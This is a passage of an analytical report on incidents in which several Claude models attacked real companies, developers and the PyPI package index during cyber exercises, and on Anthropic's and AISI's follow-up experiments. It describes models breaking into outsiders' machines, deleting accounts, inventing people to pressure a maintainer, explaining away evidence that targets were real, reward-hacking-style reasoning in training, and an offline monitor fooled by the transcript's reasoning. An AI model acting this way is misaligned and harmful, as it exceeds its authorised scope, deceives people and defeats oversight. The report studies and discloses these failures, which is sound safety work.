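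Anthropic takes the peak as a sign that the model knowingly did something that might be harmful. The inference is reasonable but uncertain, because the question may have prompted the thought.

In two smaller tests, the researchers checked whether anything besides the evidence influenced the model's answers. The model acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time just after a dangerous action and 17% of the time after other actions. It acknowledged harm 27% of the time when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic calls neither effect large. The four-point difference is hardly worth interpreting, but the doubling for private notes suggests that the model's answers depended on who would read them.

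When the model admitted some chance of real harm, the researchers also asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and declared that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, at action 81, it put the probability that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead, it called this figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2% at most, without any new evidence. In the strike-or-hold example, a program should hold at 5%, so the model's first estimate was already a reason to stop.

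### Cues that changed the words but not the actions

The most informative experiments used resampling, in which researchers edit what a model sees at a chosen point in the transcript and re-run it from there. Anthropic chose action 58, when the model was still looking at what it could reach, and action 67, when it was about to commit to publishing the package. The researchers added details suggesting a real system, such as genuine certificate information, in some re-runs and signs of a fake one in others. They let the model continue for five turns.

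At action 67, adding cues that the system was real raised the share of re-runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model still went ahead against targets outside the exercise in near 45% of re-runs, whether the added details pointed to a real system, pointed to a fake one or were absent. At action 58, it went ahead in about 74% to 89% of re-runs, and the cues had no significant effect. In one re-run, the model wrote that it seemed to have reached the real package index, or else a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

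This result is more informative because the model went ahead in 45% of re-runs. If it had gone ahead in nearly all of them, the cues might have been pushing it in the right direction but too weakly to show. At 45%, the rate had plenty of room to move either way.

The model seems to have been much more willing to accept that the server might be real than that its own actions might do harm. At the end of the re-runs, the researchers asked it whether its actions might affect real people or systems. It said they would or might in 10% of unedited re-runs, 17% of those with cues that the system was real and 3% of those with cues that it was fake. This is the expected order, but the uncertainty is large enough that the first two figures may not differ. These percentages combine both starting points, so they are not directly comparable with the 88%.

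The researchers then removed the ambiguity by adding one line to the preceding output, stating that the host was live on the public internet and was neither an emulated service nor a replica. With this line added, the model never tried to publish the package by the original route. In 22% of re-runs, it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead.

The result rules out the simplest form of recklessness, in which the model would act the same way whether or not its target was real. A program that scored its actions the same in the real world and in a simulation would have carried on. Mythos 5 behaved more like a program that picks the likelier world and acts as though it were certain, so that only overwhelming evidence changes its actions. This is dangerous outside a laboratory because real servers are not normally labeled as real.

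The added line may also have worked as a hint about the rules. In an exercise, a notice that a host is not part of the simulated network implies that the organisers want players to leave it alone. The line could have stopped the model by changing its assessment of what was allowed, even if its assessment of what was real hardly changed. Anthropic's experiment does not separate these two explanations. It would help to test a notice that the host was real but that its owner had agreed to take part.

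The results of Järviniemi and colleagues also make it hard to conclude that a plain statement fixes the problem, because Mythos 5 continued its attack even when its notes stated that the developer was a real outsider. One difference between the experiments is that Anthropic's re-runs began when the model was about to commit to its plan, whereas those for AISI began just before the attack, when the model had already done much of the preparation.

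Claude Mythos 5's search for a simulated alternative can also be read charitably, as an attempt to stay within the exercise after learning that its target was real. But the model had just mistaken a large part of the internet for a simulation, and it would have had to judge whether the next target was real by the same means.

During the original run, the model did not systematically try to find out where it was. Five times, it responded to a sign of the real internet by noting that its next step would work whether the internet was real or simulated. None of these remarks concerned a harmful action, so they only hint at indifference. Anthropic still calls the model's assessment negligent, because its plan required steps, such as looking for cryptocurrency, that were unlikely to be part of any exercise.

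### Reminders that wore off

Anthropic suspected that the model kept going largely because it had already started. To test this, the researchers inserted a user message at points near the harmful actions, limiting the scope to the hosts, services and accounts named in the task. They varied how many turns the model took between reading the message and reaching the decision.

| Turns since the reminder | Re-runs in which the model stopped |
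|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The model saw the same instruction in each of the first four rows, but the instruction stopped it less than half as often when three turns of the model's own activity followed as when the instruction came last. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and suspects that it also influenced how the model interpreted new evidence. This would fit the decline in how often the model acknowledged harm during the run, although the reminder experiment tested whether the model obeyed an instruction, not how it judged evidence.

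A rule about scope applies whatever the model believes about its surroundings, and in AISI's experiments an instruction not to attack worked much better on Mythos 5 than information about the victim. But the instruction lost half its effect within three turns, which makes it a weak safeguard for a run of 1,881 actions. These figures do not measure how well it would work at the very start of the prompt, where designers would normally put it.

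Anthropic now advises firms that test its models to phrase limits as instructions rather than as claims about the environment, for example by replacing "You do not have internet access" with "You should not access the internet". If a model is told that it has no access and then finds a connection, it may conclude that the internet is fake. An instruction not to access the internet would still apply in that case.

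### Weak evidence from inside the model

Anthropic also looked at the model's activations for signs of doubt that the model had not written down. One tool, the *template lens*, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a particular word. Uncertainty words such as "probably" and "perhaps" registered at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences. The sentences themselves contained no hedging.

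Another tool, the *natural language autoencoder*, turns activations into a paragraph of ordinary text. Anthropic applied it to 234 actions in which the model had explicitly called the environment simulated. For 44 of them (19%), the tool's text indicated that the environment was real. For example, when the model wrote about a simulated payment page, the tool's text described a real one.

Anthropic considers these results weakly suggestive and inconclusive on their own. The autoencoder can produce false descriptions, and the template lens scores single words, which are hard to interpret. The 19% would be more informative if compared with how often the tool indicates a real environment when a model is working in a simulated one. A simulated page that looks exactly like a real payment page might be described as real even if the model has correctly concluded that it is simulated.

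The researchers also ran the autoencoder on 2,430 answers in which the model had told them that its actions were harmless and its environment was simulated. In 103 of these, about 4%, the tool's output repeatedly described the model as rationalising, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic suggests that this too may have an innocent explanation. The model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated, and would probably have continued, so the phrase may simply describe the text.

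### Whether the model "believed" it

Nobody disputes that Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. The July account treated these statements as reports of a belief, but it is an open question what the word "believed" adds to the fact that the model wrote them.

Someone who attacks a server only because she believes it is a dummy will hesitate once she thinks it may be real. Mythos 5 did hesitate when the researchers told it plainly that the host was real. When they gave it cues instead, it wrote that the host might be real but went ahead just as often. Its belief that it was in a simulation therefore explains part of its conduct, but not why doubting that belief made no difference.

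A belief should also stay fairly stable when the evidence has not changed. The model's answers depended on how the question was phrased, whether the operators would supposedly see the reply, and whether the researchers challenged it. Anthropic argues that because some of the model's answers contradicted each other, at least one cannot have been an honest report of its beliefs. This assumes the model had a single belief to report. A model that forms a new estimate each time it is asked could give honest answers that conflict, much as a person with no settled opinion gives different answers to differently worded surveys.

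Anthropic found no evidence in the model's reasoning that it was explicitly aware of being dishonest or misleading, so saying that it lied would also claim too much. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and how much weight to give the model's own account.

A model can also believe that one part of its surroundings is real and another is staged. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning from the AISI incident, where the same model decided that it was probably "actually in 2026" and that GitHub was "genuinely real". It still seems to have thought the developers were part of the test. In that incident, the model had rejected the date as evidence of a simulation but found another reason to continue.

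For the run on PyPI, it is safer to say only that the model called its environment a simulation. Missing information explains its conduct at the start, when it had little to go on except a false statement from the organisers. Later it had plenty of evidence that the environment was real, but it explained most of it away. Indifference also played some part, since the model continued even when it doubted that it was in a simulation.

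### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic used language models to search records of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning for places where it might have learned to excuse harmful acts by calling them simulated. About 0.025% of its training episodes, or one in 4,000, contained this kind of reasoning. These episodes were concentrated in tasks where the model operated websites and applications through a graphical interface. Flaws in some of these tasks made the intended solution unavailable, and the model tried other things, such as inventing data, guessing large numbers of passwords or resetting other people's accounts. In one case it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card, on the grounds that this was only a sandbox.

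In training, the model was right that the websites were simulated. An agent that checks whether its surroundings are real would have behaved the same way there as one that assumes they are fake, just as two goals earned the same reward in CoinRun's training levels. Anthropic suggests that models trained mostly in simulations may lean towards concluding that they are in one whenever they are uncertain.

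The evidence that this caused the incident is weak. If training had rewarded the excuse, it should have become more common, but within the affected kinds of task it fell from 0.65% of episodes early in Mythos 5's training to 0.14% late. The late figure for Claude Opus 5 was higher, at 0.21%, but Opus 5 generally behaved better than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's later tests. A rate of one in 4,000 makes it unlikely that training simply reinforced the excuse through repeated reward, but it does not rule out an influence, since a rare habit can still matter in an unusual situation.

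Milder biased reasoning was more common, appearing in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early on and 2.0% late. This category includes any case in which the model recognised a constraint, argued its way around it and violated it. The most common argument, found in 42.1% of the flagged episodes, was that the tests would not check for the violation. The argument that nothing was real appeared in only 0.5% of them.

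Anthropic also built 12 simulated scenarios to provoke biased reasoning and ran each model through every scenario five times. Another model scored the results from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. Mythos 5 averaged about 4. Several older models scored worse, with averages between 4.5 and 5.9, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 scored much better, at 1.7 and 1.6. By this measure Mythos 5 was not unusual for its time, so a general tendency to biased reasoning cannot fully explain what set it apart from other models.

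Anthropic found no single root cause, but it found that a few training tasks it had developed would probably have helped. The tasks were impossible for a legitimate reason, and the model was rewarded only if it accepted failure and didn't try to get around the obstacle. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and another without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but by no more than the usual variation between training runs. There was weak evidence that the tasks made a model lazy, and Anthropic released the version without them, which employees found much more usable.

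Anthropic now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers went back to a point midway through Mythos 5's training, where the average score for biased reasoning was about 5.2, and continued training with a larger set of such tasks. The average fell to about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This is fairly good evidence that the training reduces biased reasoning in simulated scenarios. It is less certain that it would have stopped the model on the real internet, because the run on PyPI was far longer and its signals were more mixed than anything in Anthropic's tests before release.

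### A developer studying its own model

Anthropic trained the model, ran the exercise, chose the experiments and judged the results. It relied heavily on language models to grade the answers, and in the longer re-runs a Claude model also simulated the outside world. Anthropic acknowledges that its researchers could not check every grade by hand and that some graders may be flawed. It has more confidence in comparisons between conditions, such as 90% against 40% for the reminders, than in any single percentage, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient affects both conditions.

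The re-runs start in the middle of a transcript that already contains the model's earlier conduct, so they show how it continues from there. They are much weaker evidence of how often it would get into such a situation from the beginning.

Anthropic has an interest in an explanation that makes the incident look fixable, and it concludes that current training methods can probably deal with these faults. But the September account is less favourable to the company than the one it replaced. Anthropic also published the transcript, with light redactions, so outsiders can check its reading of the model's reasoning.

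Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in July and found three incidents. A fourth came to light in August, after staff gathering material for an outside review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, noticed transcripts that the search had left out.

Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that AISI found the same pattern in the other Mythos 5 incident. In its reasoning, the model frequently treated real targets as simulated to justify its actions. AISI's review is only a partial check because Anthropic took part in it and it covered a different run. It supports the diagnosis of the model more than the details of the PyPI experiments.

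METR has agreed to investigate the PyPI run and the three incidents with other Claude models. Its agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. The initial term is eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. If the term began when Anthropic announced it, it would have ended on 4 November, and METR seems to have published no findings on these incidents by then. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic is about the use of AI in Anthropic's research and is separate from this investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

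Two earlier METR publications give some idea of what to expect. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. In the short *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They worked only from Anthropic's report and expect different terms in future.

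For the PyPI run, METR would need to do more than read what Anthropic wrote. Anyone can study the published transcript, but repeating the re-runs with different cues and graders requires access to Mythos 5, which only a limited group of approved organisations has.

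## Three other Claude models that attacked real systems during exercises

Mythos 5 was one of four Claude models that attacked real organisations during exercises built by Irregular. The others were Claude Opus 4.7, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and an unreleased research model about as capable as Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, each model was told in its prompt that there was no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up left the internet open, and the prompt did not specify which systems were in scope.

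The research model investigated whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was not. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission. Opus 4.6 tried to give up, could not, and mistook other people's machines for part of the exercise. The exercises differed, and the research model and Opus 4.6 each have only one run, so this is not a controlled comparison. Anthropic re-ran parts of the research model's and Opus 4.7's transcripts with edited evidence to find out what would have stopped the models.

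### A replica of the internet

The research model spent its first 471 actions on the machine it was supposed to attack. The environment shut that machine down after 24 hours. The model then went looking for it and ended up on the public internet.

Unlike Mythos 5, this model tried to find out where it was. It ran tests and deliberated for roughly 50,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A certificate authority's fingerprint exactly matched the published one, which suggested the internet was real. But a well-known public storage site was missing, and one reply arrived in 0.155 seconds, which the model thought was too fast for the real internet. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet, with the clocks set to a future date.

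Anthropic showed the evidence piece by piece to a fresh instance of the model, as it had done for Mythos 5. The original model had taken 31% of the evidence as a sign of the real internet, 38% as a sign of a simulation and 24% as ambiguous, with no position on the rest. The fresh instance, which had not read the prompt saying there was no internet access, took 66% as a sign of the real internet.

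A gap of this size can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a model starts with a 1% probability that the internet is real and examines 100 independent clues, each 1.2 times as likely in one world as in the other. If 66 clues point to the real internet and 34 to a simulation, the probability rises to about 78%. If 31 point to the real internet and 38 to a simulation, it falls to about 0.3%. The actual clues were not independent, so the evidence was weaker than in this example, but the example shows that many small misreadings can add up to near-certainty in the wrong answer.

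When the researchers replayed the deliberation, the model again concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time. When they showed it only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it recognized this and never attacked those targets, but it always started searching for others that might be simulated. A model that keeps searching the real internet for a simulated target may eventually mistake a real target for a simulated one.

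In the original run, it decided that the machines near its old target belonged to other competitors in the exercise. It tried to get into several of them and got into one, where it downloaded files and installed a remote-control program. That machine belonged to a company with no connection to the exercise.

The researchers later suggested to the model that it had accepted evidence for a simulation and explained away evidence against one. Every time, it said it had been at least somewhat biased, and in 28% of its answers it also reversed its conclusion and said the environment was real. Because the question was leading, these admissions alone are weak evidence of bias. They do suggest that the model would readily reconsider its conclusion, at least when asked.

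### A stop that rarely happened again

At action 1,238, the research model recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped attacking it. Of the three models known in July to be involved, it was the newest and the only one to stop after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic said then that this pattern was consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately, though it wanted more tests.

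In later tests, Anthropic replayed the transcript from the point where the model had stopped and let it take up to ten actions. The model stopped again in only 5.5% of replays.

That is more reassuring if the model's successive decisions are independent. If it had a fresh 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would be more likely than not to stop within 130 actions. But a model that has just found a reason to continue may well find the same reason again, and could then go on indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which of these is closer to the truth.

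The stops depended on the company seeming real. When the researchers replaced its name with a fictitious one, or made other details look fake, the model never stopped. They also wrote the first sentence of the model's reasoning for it. A sentence saying that the internet was simulated reduced the rate of stopping to zero, while one saying that the situation was real raised it to 100%. With a neutral sentence the rate was 14%, so interrupting the model's reasoning may itself have had a small effect.

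The research model could therefore act on the conclusion that its target was real, but it rarely reached that conclusion on its own. The strike-or-hold program that earns the same score in both worlds is different, because it would strike even when certain that the world was real. The 100% figure needs some caution, because a sentence in the model's own reasoning states the conclusion directly instead of only giving evidence for it, and a model tends to continue from what it seems to have just written.

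The model's answers to a hypothetical question show the same gap between its principles and its actions. Researchers asked it 300 times whether it would go ahead if it were certain that its target was real. It said no 225 times, but in 210 of those cases it carried on with its task anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it planned to do.

In another set of replays, the researchers told the model that if a fault in the environment made the task impossible, it could end the task with a command, without penalty, as long as it gave a valid reason. When replays started from the point where the target had gone down, the model gave up within four turns every time. When they started from the later point where it was deliberating about the internet, it gave up within ten turns in 40% of replays.

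So the research model seems to have attacked other systems because it was looking for some way to finish, not because it preferred attacking to stopping. The new instructions may also have helped by mentioning that the environment could fail, which gave the model an innocent explanation for its missing target. Once the model had begun to deliberate, it was further into its search, and the same offer worked less than half as often.

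### A real company with a fictional company's name

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of someone who used a fictional company's chat application. In the transcript Anthropic studied most closely, it took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without success. It then looked for anything else belonging to the company and found a real business with a nearly identical name.

Opus 4.7 recognised at once that the website was real. It downloaded the users' email addresses, read their data and chat histories, and deleted an account. It stopped when the site's servers no longer responded. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in three other runs of the exercise.

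When researchers paused the transcript during the attack and asked whether the company was real, the model answered yes 89% of the time and was unsure the other 11%. When they asked whether it was authorised to access the system, it answered yes 75% of the time and again never answered no. It said the company must have made an arrangement with the organisers, since the company was reachable from the exercise network and had the right name.

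Opus 4.7 also found accounts on the real site with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left behind. CTF stands for capture-the-flag, so these accounts may have made the site look more like part of an exercise. Near the end, the model speculated that the exercise's creator had added a user to the database to serve as the flag.

Anthropic then edited the transcript and re-ran the model from there. One edit added a domain registration record showing that the business was years old, which made the site look more real. Another added a banner to the site's output saying that access was not permitted. A third put a more forceful prohibition in a message from the operator.

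| Added to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Tried to change data, get past a login or scan the site | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| Registration record | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| Banner forbidding access | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| Operator's note forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages would fit 48 re-runs in each condition, which would make the difference between 69% and 67% a single re-run. The registration record was unlikely to work because Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real. The banner addressed what the model was wrong about, and it reduced the more aggressive actions by about 90%.

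With the banner in place, the model still read pages in about a fifth of re-runs. Browsing a public page is usually harmless, so some of this activity may not have been a serious violation. The model could also have taken the banner for part of the exercise, since a designer might well add one to make the target realistic. A message from the operator is harder to dismiss this way, because the operator sets the task.

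Opus 4.7 could work out that it lacked permission, but it rarely raised the question itself. In its reasoning, it questioned who owned the site or whether it had authorisation in only 1.5% of re-runs. When researchers asked who specifically had granted permission, and whether that permission covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. In one exchange, it conceded this just after putting the probability that it was authorised at 95%.

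### An exit that did not work

In January 2026, the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its own exercise by giving its target a network address that conflicted with another machine's, which made the target unreachable. The model realised that the task had become impossible and used a command meant to let it give up, but the command didn't work because of another mistake in the set-up. The model tried seven more times during the run.

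In between, it looked for other ways to reach the target, found a route to the internet and got into someone else's machine. It collected passwords, changed the machine's settings and read one person's private information. The run ended when the model used up its token allowance.

This model never described its surroundings as simulated. In 87% of its reasoning passages, it referred to what it was attacking as part of the exercise, and it never questioned whether it had permission. It raised the possibility that it was attacking an unrelated party in about 1% of passages, all at one point in the run. When researchers later asked what the machines were, it said 79% of the time that somebody had built them for the exercise and 21% of the time that they were real systems whose owners were taking part.

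Anthropic is less worried about this incident than about the other three, largely because the model tried to give up eight times. It hasn't studied this incident as closely and didn't re-run it with edited evidence. A working exit command would quite possibly have prevented the attack, since the model was asking to leave before it had touched anybody else's machine. The research model gave up 100% of the time once it had such a command, which supports this view.

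The failed exit does not excuse what the early Opus 4.6 did next. It could have waited, as a person stuck in a broken exercise can, using nothing but tokens. Instead, it apparently took being unable to stop to mean that it had to make progress.

### Real and permitted

The research model stopped in every replay in which it began its reasoning by stating that the target was real. Opus 4.7 also stated that its target was real, but attacked it. The models acted differently because concluding that the target was real did not settle whether they were allowed to attack it.

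A company can hire security testers to attack its own real network, and a simulated system can be off limits, for example if it keeps the score or belongs to another competitor. The research model overlooked this second possibility when it inferred that its neighbours were in scope because they were other competitors' targets. Even if they had been, attacking them would have been questionable. In one of its later answers, the model wrote that it would not attack other participants' infrastructure.

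In strike-or-hold, the payoff of −100 applied whenever the world was real. For Opus 4.7, the loss should apply only if the target is both real and unauthorised. When asked to divide its confidence among three descriptions of the site, the model gave on average 27% to a system built for the exercise, 47% to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, and 25% to a real company with no connection to the exercise. That 25% is far above the 1% at which the model should have held back, and it gives attacking an expected value of about −24 under the strike-or-hold payoffs.

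The same figures show why evidence that the site was real helped so little. If the registration record had convinced Opus 4.7 that nobody had built the site for the exercise, and the other two possibilities had stayed in the same proportion to each other, the probability of an unconnected company would have risen from 25% to about 35%. But the model was already ignoring a probability of 25%. A ban on access, by contrast, removes the arrangement the model had used to justify going ahead.

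During an exercise, it is often easier for a model to tell whether it has permission to attack a target than whether the target is real. A sufficiently thorough simulation can imitate any sign of the real internet, but the people who set the task know which targets they mean and can list them. The model then only has to check an address against the list. Ordinary software can do the same check and block the connection, without having to determine whether the target is real.

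Monitors that judge whether an action is harmful can also have trouble telling real systems from simulated ones. Anthropic tested an offline monitor, in which Claude Opus 4.8 reviews transcripts after the fact, on the incidents. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the reasoning in the transcript that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. It would have flagged the research model's attack, but probably only because that model eventually noticed the harm and wrote about it. A separate classifier, which blocks dangerous actions in Anthropic's coding product, would have stopped 55% of Opus 4.7's actions but only 7% of the research model's, possibly because the research model's actions looked like an ordinary exercise.

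This weakness might also affect the search for further incidents. After finding the Opus 4.6 case, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan selected. The search found all four known incidents and no others of similar severity. This is good evidence that such attacks are rare, but Claude could miss one if the model claimed throughout that it was in a simulation and Claude accepted the claim too readily.

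### Unstated scope and impossible tasks

None of the four models had a list of permitted targets. In July, Anthropic thought Claude probably would not have gone onto the internet at all if the prompt had clearly explained what was in scope. The results for Opus 4.7 lend this some support, since a ban on access ended its attack.

But a written limit is not enough by itself. Anthropic says the reminder gradually lost its effect on the research model and Opus 4.7, as it had on Mythos 5. Anthropic later built a simulated version of the exercise that could only be solved by going outside the scope, and models broke stated limits there too.

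The missing limits seem to have mattered more because the models were stuck. The research model and Opus 4.6 both lost their targets, and Opus 4.7 had been failing for about 1,800 actions before it looked elsewhere. A model that could solve the exercise as intended would have had little reason to explore the internet. But being stuck can't be the whole explanation, because a model can also report that a task is impossible. Whether it does depends on whether it has a way to report this and whether training has taught it that such a report is an acceptable result.

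### A simulated version of the exercise

Four incidents are too few to compare models, so Anthropic built an artificial version in which an auditor model simulates the internet and its users. The researchers report how many of 150 runs included a severely harmful action by the tested model, such as planting a malicious package, faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system.

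| Model | Runs with a severely harmful act |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% |

Mythos 5 is clearly the worst, and its successors do much better. But Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 committed harmful acts more often than Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company in four runs. Anthropic has doubts about the finer ranking, because the results depend on details of how the auditor works. The auditor also tries to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates of harmful acts are probably higher than they would be in a fixed exercise.

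The main difficulty is that models are right when they call this environment a simulation. In 76% of the runs in which Mythos 5 did severe harm, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it treated the computer systems as real but the people or accounts it met as bots or actors. It never did severe harm after stating that both were real. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only after calling the environment a simulation.

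If a model correctly recognises a simulation and then acts aggressively, its behaviour may show very little about what it would do to real people. The auditor sometimes reveals the simulation, for instance with messages from supposed humans that sound like a language model wrote them. Such clues would be absent on the real internet, so a model that relied on them might behave well there.

How often such a model would do harm in the real world depends on how often it mistakes the real world for a simulation and how often it does harm when it thinks it is in one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model recognises the artificial exercise in half of its runs and does severe harm in 60% of those, for an overall rate of 30%. In runs on real systems, it would do severe harm 1.2% of the time if it mistook the systems for simulated ones in 2% of runs, and 42% of the time if it did so in 70%.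 Anthropic's test would give 30% in both cases.

In the replication, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 called the environment a simulation less often than Mythos 5 did, and they were also less likely to take severe actions when they did call it one. The second improvement does not depend on telling a game from reality.

Anthropic also had other models continue the real transcripts from just before the harmful acts, which avoids the problem of an artificial internet. Mythos 5.1 declined to take the next step about 85% of the time in Mythos 5's transcript, 75% in the research model's and 82% in Opus 4.7's. Opus 5 declined every time in Mythos 5's transcript but almost never in the research model's, where the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 declined about 85% of the time. Opus 5 may be much better at rejecting some excuses than others. These tests cover a single turn and begin with another model's actions,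 so they are a rough guide at best.

A third set of tests gave models coding tasks that they could not finish without probing or breaking the boundary of their simulated workspace. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the worst on this test too, although its own chart shows a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6, at 70%. Several models therefore show this behaviour, even in exercises that do not ask for an attack.

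### The UK institute's test

In the AISI test, the agents had internet access by design. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of these runs among the 43 with Mythos 5. The tenth was one of 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other five models had none.

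In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but noted that in several cases human vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, had prevented it.

AISI had not told the agents to avoid using the internet against people, because it had not thought this necessary. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to think no solution existed within the intended scope. But agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so impossible tasks do not fully explain the behavior. AISI (2026) later defined alignment as including respect for the limits a model has been given, which leaves open how much a model should infer when none are stated.

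The August report called the evidence on whether the agents thought their targets were real "a mixed picture", and it could not establish when an agent had understood that its actions were real. The October investigation by Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often called its targets simulated and gave invalid reasons for this. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the invalid reasons never favoured the conclusion that the targets were real. Honest confusion should produce some mistakes in both directions, so this is fairly good evidence of bias.

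Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the model called the project's maintainers part of the simulation while describing other users in the same conversation as real people. It is hard to think of evidence that would support this division, and the maintainers were the people the model needed to deceive.

Infobae also reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays of the incident, but in only 13% when the researchers had first edited its notes to warn that real people could be hurt. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped in 2% of replays, or 5% with explicit evidence that the developers were real. Kumari reports that three other models, replayed from a particular point in the transcript, began the attack in 0% to 13% of cases.

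The drop from 83% to 13% contrasts with AISI's own experiments, in which Mythos 5 attacked in almost all runs despite being given facts about the victim. The wording may explain some of the difference, since a warning about harm is close to an instruction, while the model has to draw its own conclusion from a fact about the developer. The stage of the attack probably matters too, because the evidence had little effect once the attack had begun.

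### Google, Meta and OpenAI

The Indian Express lists Google, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI among the developers that have disclosed undesired behaviour by AI agents in recent months, and Kumari mentions an incident involving Meta's model Muse Spark. Neither article describes what those models took their targets to be, so these accounts do not help determine whether a model was confused, indifferent or convinced that it had permission.

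Anthropic points out that before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they exploited a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated environment, whereas the Claude models used a connection that was already open. Having to break through a barrier is a sign that somebody wanted to keep the agent in, and the Claude models did not have that sign. It is not conclusive, because players in a capture-the-flag exercise are supposed to defeat barriers, and an agent could mistake the barrier around the exercise for another puzzle.

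Anthropic also built a simplified imitation of the Hugging Face attack. It told each model that it was in a security exercise and that exploiting an unrelated weakness would not count. None of the eight released Claude models it tested, including Mythos 5, attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained in environments that encourage cheating attacked it in 38% of runs. All of these models received the same description of the exercise, so the difference came from training, not from better information about what was real.
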